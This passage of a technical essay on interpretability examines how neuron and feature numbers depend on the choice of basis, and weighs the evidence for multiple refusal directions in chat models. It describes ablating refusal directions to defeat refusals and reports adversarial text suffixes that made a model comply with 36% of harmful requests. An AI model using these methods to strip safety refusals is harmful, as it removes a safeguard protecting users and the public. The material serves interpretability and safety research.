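ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here φ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. Each row of W_enc detects a feature, and the matching column of W_dec is the direction the feature adds to the reconstruction. Training minimises |h − ĥ|² plus a penalty on the sum of the feature activations, added up over many activations h.

Suppose an orthogonal matrix Q changes h to Qh. The converted autoencoder has

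W_enc' = W_enc Qᵀ, W_dec' = Q W_dec, b_dec' = Q b_dec

and keeps b_enc. The encoder now computes φ(W_enc QᵀQh + b_enc), which is the old f, so every feature is active on the same tokens and to the same degree. The reconstruction becomes Qĥ. Its error has the same length as before, because |Qh − Qĥ| = |h − ĥ|, and the penalty is unchanged because f is. Sweeney proves this for signed permutations, but the proof uses only the orthogonality of the matrix and therefore covers rotations as well.

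If a stretching matrix A replaced Q, the encoder W_enc A⁻¹ would still produce the same feature activations, but the reconstruction error would change. A dictionary that was optimal before might therefore not be optimal afterwards. This matters for autoencoders trained on the values inside attention heads, where stretching is possible.

The feature numbers depend on a separate choice, the order of the features. Reordering the encoder's rows and biases and the decoder's columns in the same way leaves the reconstruction and the penalty unchanged, so the training objective doesn't fix the base64 detector at 2,357. Its position depends on the random initialization and the course of training.

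In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov address this problem between layers of one model. They hypothesise that most features persist across layers, but autoencoders trained on different layers list them in different orders. They match the lists with a permutation computed from the autoencoders' weights. Since the residual stream uses the same coordinates at every layer, rotating the whole stream would turn both dictionaries together, preserving the cosines between their directions and any match based on those cosines.

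When a model's basis is changed exactly, an autoencoder trained on its activations must be converted exactly too. Sweeney relabelled TinyLlama's coordinates with a signed permutation, and the correctly converted autoencoder had a normalised reconstruction error of 0.004. Leaving out the sign flips raised the error to 1.08, slightly worse than always guessing the average activation.

A fitted map between two different models can fail just as badly. Sweeney used a fitted rotation to move an autoencoder trained on Qwen2.5-1.5B to that model's math-specialized descendant. The autoencoder's error rose from 0.301 to 1.115, compared with 0.329 for an autoencoder trained on the descendant. Training a new autoencoder creates a different problem, because separate runs can find different features, not just the same ones in a different order.

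### Entries in an attribution list

An attribution method gives each part of a model a score for its contribution to an output and lists the parts with the highest scores. A common score for a coordinate is its activation multiplied by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that coordinate:

score of coordinate i = hᵢgᵢ

A signed permutation only reorders these scores. If it flips the sign of hᵢ, it also flips the sign of gᵢ, and the two minus signs cancel. A rotation can change the scores themselves. On the harbour map, suppose h is (3, 4) and the gradient g is (1, 2), so the scores are 3 and 8. On the turned grid, h is (5, 0) and g is (2.2, 0.4), so the scores are 11 and 0, and all the credit goes to the first coordinate.

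The scores still add up to 11 because their sum is g·h, the product of a read-out vector and an activation, which is the same under every invertible change of coordinates. The total therefore depends only on the model and the prompt, but how it is divided among residual coordinates also depends on the basis.

Lists of neurons avoid this problem because rotating the hidden units would change the model, but they still depend on how the researcher calculates the scores. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) ranked MLP neurons in Pythia-1b by activation times gradient. Two versions of the method, one that blocked the gradient from flowing through later MLPs and one that didn't, agreed on 42 of the top 50 neurons but only 356 of the top 1,024. A third version, based on integrated gradients, shared 44 of the top 50 with the main method, and both ranked all 18 neurons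 of the final circuit in their top 35. In this model, the highest-ranked neurons are therefore fairly consistent across methods, but being in the top 1,024 is weak evidence that a neuron matters.

Rankings of a model's parts by gradients alone can change even when the parts keep their identities. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, studied rankings of attention heads. Multiplying a head's queries by c and dividing its keys by c leaves every output the same, but it divides the gradient for the query weights by c and multiplies the gradient for the key weights by c. If both gradients start with length 1, their joint length is √2, or about 1.41. With c = 10, their lengths become 0.1 and 10, and the joint length rises to about 10, which can move the head to the top of the ranking.

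Kim proves that such rescaling can produce any ranking of the heads, as long as none of the gradients involved is zero. In 66 tests on language-understanding models, the top three heads before and after rescaling typically shared only one head. In the most extreme of 14 pruning tests, Kim removed the 22 lowest-ranked heads from each of two equivalent versions of a model that classifies film reviews. The two sets of removed heads differed in four heads. One pruned model was right 94.84% of the time and the other 50.92%, about the same as guessing.

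Published models are less unbalanced than this example with c = 10. In the eight that Kim checked, factors between 0.837 and 1.077 were enough to balance the paired matrices. But rankings changed even under the mildest rescalings tested. Multiplying each activation or weight by its own gradient avoids this problem, because when rescaling makes one larger, it makes the other smaller by the same factor.

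### Sweeney's relabelling audits

Sweeney proposes a test for claims that contain coordinate numbers. A researcher relabels the model in a way that cannot affect its outputs, checks that the outputs are the same, and repeats the analysis. The new numbers should differ from the old ones, but match them once the researcher maps them back.

Sweeney shuffled the hidden units in BERT to test its knowledge neurons. The layers computed the same function, but typically neither of the two neurons kept its index. Mapping the new indices back to the old ones recovered both. Sweeney also relabelled the coordinates of the residual stream in four decoder-only language models and ranked them by gradient times activation. The logits stayed the same up to rounding, but the top ten lists before and after relabelling had no indices in common. After the indices were mapped back, all ten agreed. The check of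 the refusal direction gave the same pattern.

The conversion rules guarantee these results, as they did for steering, but other methods could fail the same audits. A ranking of heads by raw gradients fails if the relabelling includes rescaling, and mapping the numbers back doesn't fix the ranking. A ranking of residual coordinates by gradient times activation passes under a signed permutation but would fail under a dense rotation, so what an audit can detect depends on the relabelling.

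A researcher who creates the relabelling also knows how to undo it. Without a record of the relabelling, a researcher can often recover it from activations. Sweeney pairs coordinates by the absolute value of their correlation, then uses the sign of the correlation to tell whether a coordinate was flipped. In a relabelled copy of TinyLlama, 22 tokens of text were enough to place all 2,048 coordinates correctly. Matching by the largest positive correlation placed only about half the coordinates correctly in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. This method fails on coordinates whose sign has flipped because they are perfectly anticorrelated with their true partners.

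Matching different models takes much more text. Between Qwen2.5-1.5B and its mathematical descendant, a fit on 39 tokens agreed with a fit on 36,010 tokens for 5.7% of coordinates, while a fit on 27,044 tokens agreed for 93.6%. Full agreement would show only that the fit is stable, because there is no exact relabelling between these two models to compare it with.

### When a number is a good address

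Coordinate numbers are still useful within one fixed checkpoint. Everyone who downloads the same file will find the same weights at neuron 2,141 in layer 9, and can switch that neuron off and measure what happens. A number is also the most convenient way to tell software which neuron to edit. Sweeney argues only that claims with numbers are relative to a choice of coordinates, not that they are wrong.

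The address often still works after further training, which usually preserves the numbering. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) relies on this when it compares attribution results for base models and their instruction-tuned versions. It measures overlap as the number of components shared by two lists divided by the number that appear in either. For the ten highest-ranked components, the overlap was between 0.54 and 0.82 in the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, or seven to nine shared components out of ten. Random lists would rarely exceed 0.05. Shuffling the components of one model before the comparison would have made it look as if instruction tuning had replaced nearly all of the top-ranked ones.

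*Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* assumes that the neurons responsible for a type of fact stay the same in different contexts. The model file fixes each neuron's number, but only experiments can show whether that neuron does the same job in a new context.

### What a reproducible claim should include

A model's name often does not identify an exact checkpoint. Kim lists several compression methods that change a model's coordinates while preserving its function. These methods balance weights between layers, move scale from activations into weights, or rotate the residual stream. A paper should therefore give the exact revision of the weights and say whether any tool has altered them. For one analysis, Sweeney publishes revision identifiers and a checksum for every normalisation gain vector, so readers can confirm that they have the same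 numbers.

The claim should also name the space. "Dimension 2,000 of layer 14" could mean a residual coordinate before or after the layer, a hidden unit or an autoencoder feature. The paper should state whether layers and units are numbered from zero or one, since researchers use both conventions. For residual coordinates, it should also state whether the normalisation gains are separate or absorbed, and whether the activations come from before or after the gains.

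A functional description helps readers find a neuron if its number has changed. It might include which inputs activate the neuron, what it writes to the residual stream and what happens when it is switched off. The relabelling check then shows whether the analysis finds the same object under a different name. Kim recommends comparing outputs before rankings, because a difference between rankings means little if the supposed relabelling has changed the model.

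Consider the loose claim "Neuron 5,120 in layer 14 is Llama's safety neuron". A more precise version, with invented results, could read:

> In the published weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (revision and checksum attached, gains not absorbed), hidden unit 5,120 of the layer 14 MLP contributes to refusals. Layers and units count from zero, and a unit's activation is the product of the gate and the linear branch. Setting this unit's activation to zero at every token lowered the refusal rate on 100 harmful requests from 95% to 81%. Zeroing any one of 50 random units in that layer lowered the rate by at most 2 percentage points. Unit 5,120's activations are largest in magnitude on requests about weapons. Randomly reordering the layer's units and randomly rescaling their linear branches changed no logit by more than 0.001, and the same search selected this unit at its new number.

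The new version replaces "safety neuron" with a measured effect, and the comparison with random units makes it harder to attribute that effect to general damage. It describes the activations by their magnitude because their sign is a convention in a gated MLP. It also drops the word "the", since finding one neuron that contributes to refusals doesn't show that it is the only one. Someone studying a separately trained model could not use the number 5,120, but could search for a unit that responds to requests about weapons and whose removal reduces refusals.

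## Whether there is one refusal direction to find

A chat model can have several refusal directions. Researchers have found perpendicular vectors in the same model, written in the same coordinates, that each suppress refusals when removed and cause them when added.

A change of basis cannot explain this, because it maps each refusal direction to exactly one direction in the new coordinates. The only other possibility is a hidden symmetry, meaning a rotation Q that turns v into r but leaves every weight unchanged. Such a Q would have to map each token's embedding to itself. Llama-3 8B has about 128,000 embeddings, which should easily span its 4,096 dimensions. If they do, a Q that fixes them all must be the identity, so it cannot turn v into r.

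### Refusal cones

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of computing a difference in means. They kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted only a vector r of length 1, to minimise a weighted sum of three penalties:

- how badly the model predicts a compliant answer to a harmful request after ablation of r
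- how badly it predicts a refusal of a harmless request after addition of r
- how much ablation of r changes its predictions on harmless requests

The target answers and refusals came from steering the same model with its difference in means. Ablating the optimised direction in Llama-3 8B gave an attack success score of 80.3 on JailbreakBench, compared with 79.7 for the difference in means. It also lowered the model's TruthfulQA score less, from 52.8 to 51.0, whereas ablating the difference in means lowered it to 48.7.

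They then looked for whole regions of refusal directions. Take N perpendicular vectors b₁ to b_N of length 1, and consider every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λᵢ negative and at least one positive

These combinations form a cone, which for N = 2 is the quarter of a plane between b₁ and b₂. Wollschläger and colleagues applied the same penalties to the vectors bᵢ and to random directions between them, and made the bᵢ perpendicular again after each step. To test a cone, they drew 256 random directions from it and ablated each one.

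They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 families. But as the number of dimensions rose, more of the sampled directions worked poorly, especially in the smaller Qwen models. In Gemma 2 2B, performance dropped beyond four dimensions.

### A single read-out can produce a cone

A single mechanism can produce a cone of refusal directions. Suppose a model refuses whenever the sum of an activation's components along b₁ and b₂ exceeds 4. A harmful request has the components (3, 3), so the sum is 6 and the model refuses. Ablating b₁ leaves (0, 3), whose sum is 3, so the model no longer refuses. Ablating b₂ has the same effect, and ablating the direction halfway between them leaves (0, 0). Ablating any direction in the cone between b₁ and b₂ lowers the sum to 3 or less.

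Addition also works for every direction in the cone. A harmless request with components (0.5, 0.5) has a sum of 1, and adding a vector of length 4 along any of these directions raises the sum to at least 5. All of them therefore pass both tests, although refusal depends on a single read-out vector, b₁ + b₂. Ablating b₁ − b₂, which lies outside the cone, leaves (3, 3) unchanged.

If there were five components, each equal to 3, instead of two, ablating one of the bᵢ would leave 80% of the sum. Directions at the edge of a large cone would then fail first, and Wollschläger and colleagues report that the bᵢ tend to degrade first. This means that the dimension of a cone is not a count of refusal mechanisms, although the agreement doesn't show that real models work like the example.

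### Perpendicular directions can still interact

If v and r are perpendicular, ablating v from an activation leaves the activation's component along r unchanged. This holds only at the point of the intervention, because later layers compute from the altered activation. Suppose an activation has a component of 4 along v and 1 along r, and the next layer adds half of the v component to the r component. The r component normally rises to 3, but it stays at 1 if a researcher ablates v first.

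Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of interaction in Gemma 2 2B. They searched for a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means, then recorded the cosine between each direction and the model's activations on 128 harmful requests. Ablating either direction made the activations less aligned with the other in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter condition, under which two directions are *representationally independent* if ablating either one leaves the cosine between the activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer considered. The condition uses cosines, so it depends on the inner product, but rotating the residual stream does not affect it. To find such directions, they added a fourth penalty on the squared changes in these cosines over the first 90% of the layers.

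The search found several directions that were approximately independent of the difference in means and of each other. Each suppressed refusal more than a random direction did, although the ones found later were weaker. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions together suppressed more refusals, and ablating four or more suppressed more than ablating the difference in means alone. Ablating several differences in means from different layers brought no such improvement.

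Text inputs can also change a model's activations along at least one of these directions. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised text suffixes partly to reduce the activations' alignment with the first independent direction. The suffixes reduced it, and the model complied with 36% of harmful requests, about as often as when the direction was ablated. This is evidence that prompts, as well as direct edits to the activations, can affect refusal through this direction.

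Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that these directions are separate *mechanisms*, which is harder to establish. In the example with one read-out, ablating b₁ leaves the component along b₂ unchanged, and ablating both lowers the sum further than ablating one. The two directions would look independent and their effects would accumulate, even though both act through the same read-out. Wollschläger and colleagues also note that they optimised all their directions towards the same target texts, which may have made fully distinct mechanisms harder to find.

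### Eleven kinds of refusal

Differences in means can also give several refusal directions if researchers vary the prompts. Joad and colleagues computed 11 directions from categories such as hate speech, requests with missing information, and questions that treat the model as a person. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between these directions range from −0.06 to 0.92. Sampling noise cannot explain this spread, because when they recomputed a direction from other prompts in the same category, the average cosine between versions was at least 0.95.

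Part of the similarity between categories may come from the harmless prompts. Ten of the 11 directions were computed by subtracting an average over prompts from the same harmless pool. Subtracting a shared vector can make unrelated directions look similar. If a₁, a₂ and b are perpendicular vectors of equal length, a₁ and a₂ have a cosine of 0, but a₁ − b and a₂ − b have a cosine of 0.5. The effect is not always this large, since the directions for general safety and incomplete requests used the same pool and have a cosine of only 0.13.

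The finding that all 11 directions have nearly the same effect depends on how strongly Joad and colleagues steered. They tested Gemma on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. At strength 100, it refused 98% to 100% of the harmful prompts and 88% to 100% of the harmless ones, so close to the maximum that the directions could not differ much. At strength 60, the refusal rate on harmless prompts ranged from 47% for the incomplete-request direction to 100% for the directions for hate speech, crime and unqualified advice.

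The directions differed more clearly under ablation. Joad and colleagues chose the test prompts so that the unsteered model would refuse half of the harmful ones. Gemma refused none of these when they ablated the crime or hate-speech direction, but still refused 45% when they ablated the direction for questions that treat the model as a person. Llama-3.1-8B still refused 35% to 64% whichever direction they ablated, which they attribute to redundant paths. The 50% baseline is somewhat uncertain, because in one of their tables unsteered Llama refuses 44% of harmful prompts and 26% of harmless ones.

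Whether two refusal directions are equivalent also depends on how behaviour is measured. A model asked how to steal money replied that it did not understand when steered along the incomplete-request direction, but condemned the theft as immoral and illegal when steered along the direction for inappropriate topics. A classifier that only detects refusals gives both replies the same label.

### Autoencoders that disagree

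Joad and colleagues use features from a sparse autoencoder to explain the similar effects. For each of the 11 categories, they listed the 1,000 features that best separated refusals from ordinary answers at layer 20 of Gemma. Of the autoencoder's 16,384 features, 517 appeared in all 11 lists. They interpret these as a shared core of refusal, with other features responsible for its style. Ten of the lists used the same pool of harmless prompts, which may have increased the overlap, because a feature that is rarely active on those prompts is more likely to make all ten.

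A different autoencoder might also divide the same activations into different features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. With dictionaries of about 131,000 features for an MLP in Llama 3 8B, runs shared only about 30% of their features. The model, its coordinates and the training data were the same each time, so neither a rotation nor a reordering of the dictionary accounts for the difference. Autoencoders with ReLU and a penalty on total activation shared more features between runs than those that keep a fixed number of the largest activations.

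Paulo and Belrose treat an autoencoder's dictionary as one useful way to decompose activations, not as a complete list of the features a model uses. A feature labelled "refusal" can still affect the model's behaviour, but finding it in one dictionary does not show that it is the model's only refusal feature, or even that retraining the autoencoder would produce it again.

### The argument that steering vectors are not identifiable

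Venkatesh and Kurapath make a more general claim, that no amount of evidence from a model's outputs can single out one steering vector. Their main argument keeps the weights and coordinates fixed:

1. For small α, adding αv to an activation h changes the logits by approximately αJv, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix that gives the sensitivity of every logit to every coordinate of h.
2. J has a null space, which means that there are nonzero vectors n with Jn = 0.
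3. For any such n and any number β, J(v + βn) = Jv.
4. Therefore, infinitely many vectors that point in different directions have the same effect as v.

For example, if J has the rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the third coordinate does not affect the logits. The vectors (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 5) then change the logits in the same way.

The algebra is correct, but J depends on the prompt, so a vector n that has no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another. Venkatesh and Kurapath define equivalent vectors as those that give the same outputs on every prompt and at every strength, so n would have to lie in the null space of J for every prompt. They recognise this in an appendix, where they assume that the null spaces for different prompts overlap.

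A LayerNorm model always has one such vector, the all-ones vector, because every LayerNorm discards that component. The two models Venkatesh and Kurapath tested, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, use RMSNorm, which does not discard it. Other directions that every later layer ignores may be rare. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) checked GPT-2 Small's residual stream after layer 8 and found no direction that the weight matrices of all later components ignore.

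Venkatesh and Kurapath instead rely on approximate null spaces, which consist of directions that the logits respond to only weakly. This supports a weaker conclusion, because β can no longer be any number. If the response to n is 1% of the response to v, adding n hardly changes the logits, but adding 100n changes them about as much as adding v does.

The linear approximation also limits β. Suppose an activation has length 10 and we add a perpendicular vector of length 10 that every weight matrix maps to zero. The activation's length rises to 14.1, so after the next RMSNorm its original components are 71% as large as they would have been without the added vector. The vector therefore changes the output through the normalization alone.

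### Testing the evidence for large null spaces

Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the null space by recording activations on 200 prompts, computing their covariance matrix and counting the singular values above 0.01. They treated this count as the number of dimensions that affect the outputs. A quarter of the way through Llama's layers, the count was 57 out of 4,096.

A covariance matrix computed from 200 activations has a rank of at most 200, so the method would classify at least 95% of Llama's dimensions as inert even if every one of them affected the logits. It also measures the wrong property, which is how activations vary on these prompts. The Jacobian would show which changes affect the later layers' output. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check whether the covariance and the Jacobian have the same null space.

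The reported fractions also contain an arithmetic error, at least in the version online in April 2026. The stated formula is (d − rank)/d, where d is the model's width. For a rank of 57 and d = 4,096, this gives 0.986, but the paper reports 0.943. All six reported fractions equal 1 − rank/1,000, so the calculation seems to have used 1,000 instead of d. For Qwen, with 2,048 dimensions, the reported 0.861 is impossible under the stated formula, because 200 prompts limit the rank to 200 and the fraction must therefore be at least 0.902.

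In the behavioural tests, Venkatesh and Kurapath added a random vector perpendicular to v and checked whether the steered text changed. Classifiers scored the text for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They compared the scores using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and counted anything below 0.2 as equivalent. With ten random vectors per trait, the average d was between 0.06 and 0.19.

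But the random vectors had length 1, and v was an unscaled difference in means. If v had length 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 would turn it by less than 6 degrees. Similar text would then be expected, and would be weak evidence about the many directions further from v. In a test on several sets of prompts, some differences reached about 0.7. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute these to the classifiers' higher variance on truthfulness and agreeableness, although a larger standard deviation would normally make Cohen's d smaller.

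They also compared the difference in means with the first principal component of the activations. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54, yet the steered texts differed by only 0.19 on Cohen's scale. This result is hard to interpret because the reported comparison doesn't include how far each vector moved the scores from those of the unsteered model. Two vectors that both did almost nothing would also count as equivalent.

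One test used perpendicular vectors of the same length as v, and measured their effect by the distance between logits instead of by classifier scores. The table shows how far the logits moved when steering with v began, when a perpendicular vector was added to v, and when a random vector of the same length replaced v. The last column gives the predicted distance for that replacement.

| Model and trait | Steering with v | Adding a perpendicular vector | Replacing v with a random vector | Prediction |
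|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, formality | 43.7 | 40.9 | 57.8 | 59.9 |
| Qwen, sentiment | 67.6 | 62.8 | 86.2 | 92.2 |
| Qwen, truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 | 165.9 | 163.6 |
| Qwen, politeness | 53.1 | 53.0 | 73.1 | 75.0 |
| Qwen, agreeableness | 75.7 | 64.6 | 96.9 | 99.5 |
| Llama, formality | 119.1 | 64.4 | 136.6 | 135.4 |
| Llama, sentiment | 87.7 | 61.8 | 100.9 | 107.3 |
| Llama, truthfulness | 206.0 | 121.3 | 226.7 | 239.1 |
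| Llama, politeness | 116.9 | 98.7 | 144.3 | 153.0 |
| Llama, agreeableness | 120.0 | 85.0 | 128.0 | 147.0 |

Venkatesh and Kurapath divide the distance for adding a perpendicular vector to v by the distance for replacing v with a random vector. The ratio ranges from 0.47 to 0.73, from which they conclude that perpendicular vectors disturb the model less than random ones. But a random vector in thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to v, so the main difference between the two conditions is that the first keeps v and the second removes it.

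Replacing a unit vector v with a perpendicular unit vector is a change of length √2, while adding a perpendicular unit vector is a change of length 1. If the logits respond about equally to all these vectors, the lengths alone would give a ratio of 1/√2, or about 0.71. For Qwen, the five ratios are between 0.67 and 0.73.

Llama's ratios are lower because its logits respond more strongly to v than to a random direction. The prediction in the table allows for this. It assumes that the random vector moves the logits as far as the perpendicular one does, and at right angles to the movement caused by v. The combined distance is then the square root of the sum of the two squared distances. The predictions are within about 7% of the measurements in nine cases and 15% too high in the tenth, so the ratios are not evidence that perpendicular vectors are special.

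The same data are evidence against a large null space. If only 127 of Qwen's 2,048 dimensions affected the logits, all equally, and v lay within them, a random vector of the same length should move the logits about 25% as far as v (√(127/2048)). The perpendicular vectors moved them 85% to 105% as far. For Llama, the corresponding prediction is 12%, and the measurements range from 54% to 84%.

The conclusion is partly right, because successful steering does not show that a vector is the only one with its effect. If an exact null direction exists, this follows without any experiment. The refusal cones are better evidence for it, since Wollschläger and colleagues checked that directions far apart each change refusal. However, neither the proof nor these measurements show that most directions have no effect, or that two arbitrary perpendicular vectors steer a model in the same way.

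### Changing behaviour through an unused direction

A direction can also control behaviour when a researcher intervenes, even if the model does not normally use it. Makelov and colleagues show this for subspace patching. The method runs a model on one input but replaces the activation's component along a chosen direction with its value from another input. If h comes from the current input, h* from the other one, and v has length 1, then

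h → h + (v·h* − v·h)v

Their example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input x to its output y:

h = (x, 0, x), y = 2h₂ + h₃

The third unit carries the input, x, to the output. The first unit also contains x, but it has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output, but it is always zero.

Suppose the current input is 1 and the other input is 5. Patching the third unit turns (1, 0, 1) into (1, 0, 5), so the output changes from 1 to 5. Patching the first unit gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1. Patching the second unit changes nothing, because it is zero for both inputs. The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines the first two units. The components along v differ by 4/√2, so patching along v adds (2, 2, 0) and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as after patching the third unit.

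The patch works because the first unit supplies information about the input, and the mixed direction transfers it to the second unit, which can change the output. Makelov and colleagues call the first unit causally disconnected and the second dormant.

Directional ablation has the same problem. For x = 5, ablating v turns (5, 0, 5) into (2.5, −2.5, 5), and the output falls from 5 to 0. A researcher could conclude that the network had been using the component along v, although ablating either of the first two units alone does not change the output. The second unit has zero variance, yet the output is more sensitive to it than to any other unit, so a covariance matrix cannot show which directions affect the output.

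Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. In one example, the model reads a sentence that first mentions Mary and John and then ends "John gave a bottle of milk to". The correct next word is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. They optimised a direction in the hidden units of the layer 8 MLP so that patching it would make the model behave as if the two names had appeared in the opposite order. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

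| What they patched | Reduction in preference |
|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| All the MLP's hidden units | −8% |
| Direction in the residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% |
| The whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% |

The MLP has 3,072 hidden units but writes to only 768 coordinates, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden space are exactly disconnected from its output. Removing the disconnected part of the MLP direction eliminated most of the direction's effect. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which suggests that the patch's success is weak evidence about what the MLP had learned.

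For the residual stream, they defined "disconnected" more narrowly, as the part that three attention heads known to move names do not read when forming their queries. Removing that part made little difference. They consider the residual stream a safer place for such searches because every update at a token passes through it. This is reassuring for refusal directions, which researchers usually look for in the stream, but a direction found by optimising the model's behaviour may still be one the model does not normally use.

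### The reply to the patching argument

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They also argue that the illusions in real models come from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

The three-unit network shows why the definition is difficult to apply. Makelov and colleagues note that a rotation of its hidden layer can exchange the roles of the two directions. Suppose the new axes are (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 2) and (−1, 1, 1), each rescaled to length 1. The activation (x, 0, x) then has the components (0.71x, 1.22x, 0), and the output is 1.41 times the first component plus 1.73 times the third. The supposedly illusory direction (1, 1, 0) now carries the input to the output by itself. The old third unit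 is a mixture of (1, −1, 2), which doesn't affect the output, and (−1, 1, 1), along which the activation never varies.

For this linear network, then, changing the axes can change whether a patch is labelled "illusory" without changing the patch's effect. Makelov and colleagues reply that in a real transformer, the equivalent rotation would have to mix the activations of different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream. They argue that because components do different kinds of work, the boundaries between them are meaningful in an explanation. This is a reasonable defence of the GPT-2 result, but it relies on knowledge of the model's structure that can't be obtained from the patch alone.

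### Evidence that a model uses a direction

To show that a model normally uses a refusal direction, researchers need to observe the model without intervening on it. They can start by checking that the component along r differs between ordinary harmful and harmless requests. A difference-in-means direction usually passes this check because it is calculated from such a difference, but a direction found by optimisation might not.

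Researchers also need to find which parts of the model write to r and which read from it. Makelov and colleagues did this for their residual-stream direction in GPT-2 Small. Attention heads already known to carry name-position information wrote to it. The direction's cosine similarity with the one to which the name-moving heads were most sensitive was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors. A comparable result for refusal would require identifying the heads or MLPs that raise the component along r on harmful requests, and showing that blocking only their contribution along r reduces refusals.

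Patching is useful here if researchers choose the values carefully. They could replace the r component of a harmful request's activation with that of a harmless one, which keeps the component within its normal range. Its combination with the rest of the activation could still be unusual, as (3, 2, 1) is in the three-unit network, so they should compare the patched activation with ones the model produces naturally. They should also split r into the part that known later components read and the remainder, and patch each separately.

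Comparisons between directions need vectors of equal length, several steering strengths below saturation, an unsteered baseline and random controls. To test the null-space argument directly, researchers could compute J on many prompts, find directions that barely change the logits on any of them, and add vectors in those directions, scaled to the length of v. If behaviour stayed the same on new prompts, the two steering vectors would be equivalent in practice over that range.

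Showing that r is the *only* refusal direction would require searching for others, including directions perpendicular to r and ones that stay active after r has been ablated. Finding none would support the claim only as far as the search was thorough. Wollschläger and colleagues did find others in the models they tested, so for those models it is more accurate to call r "a refusal direction".
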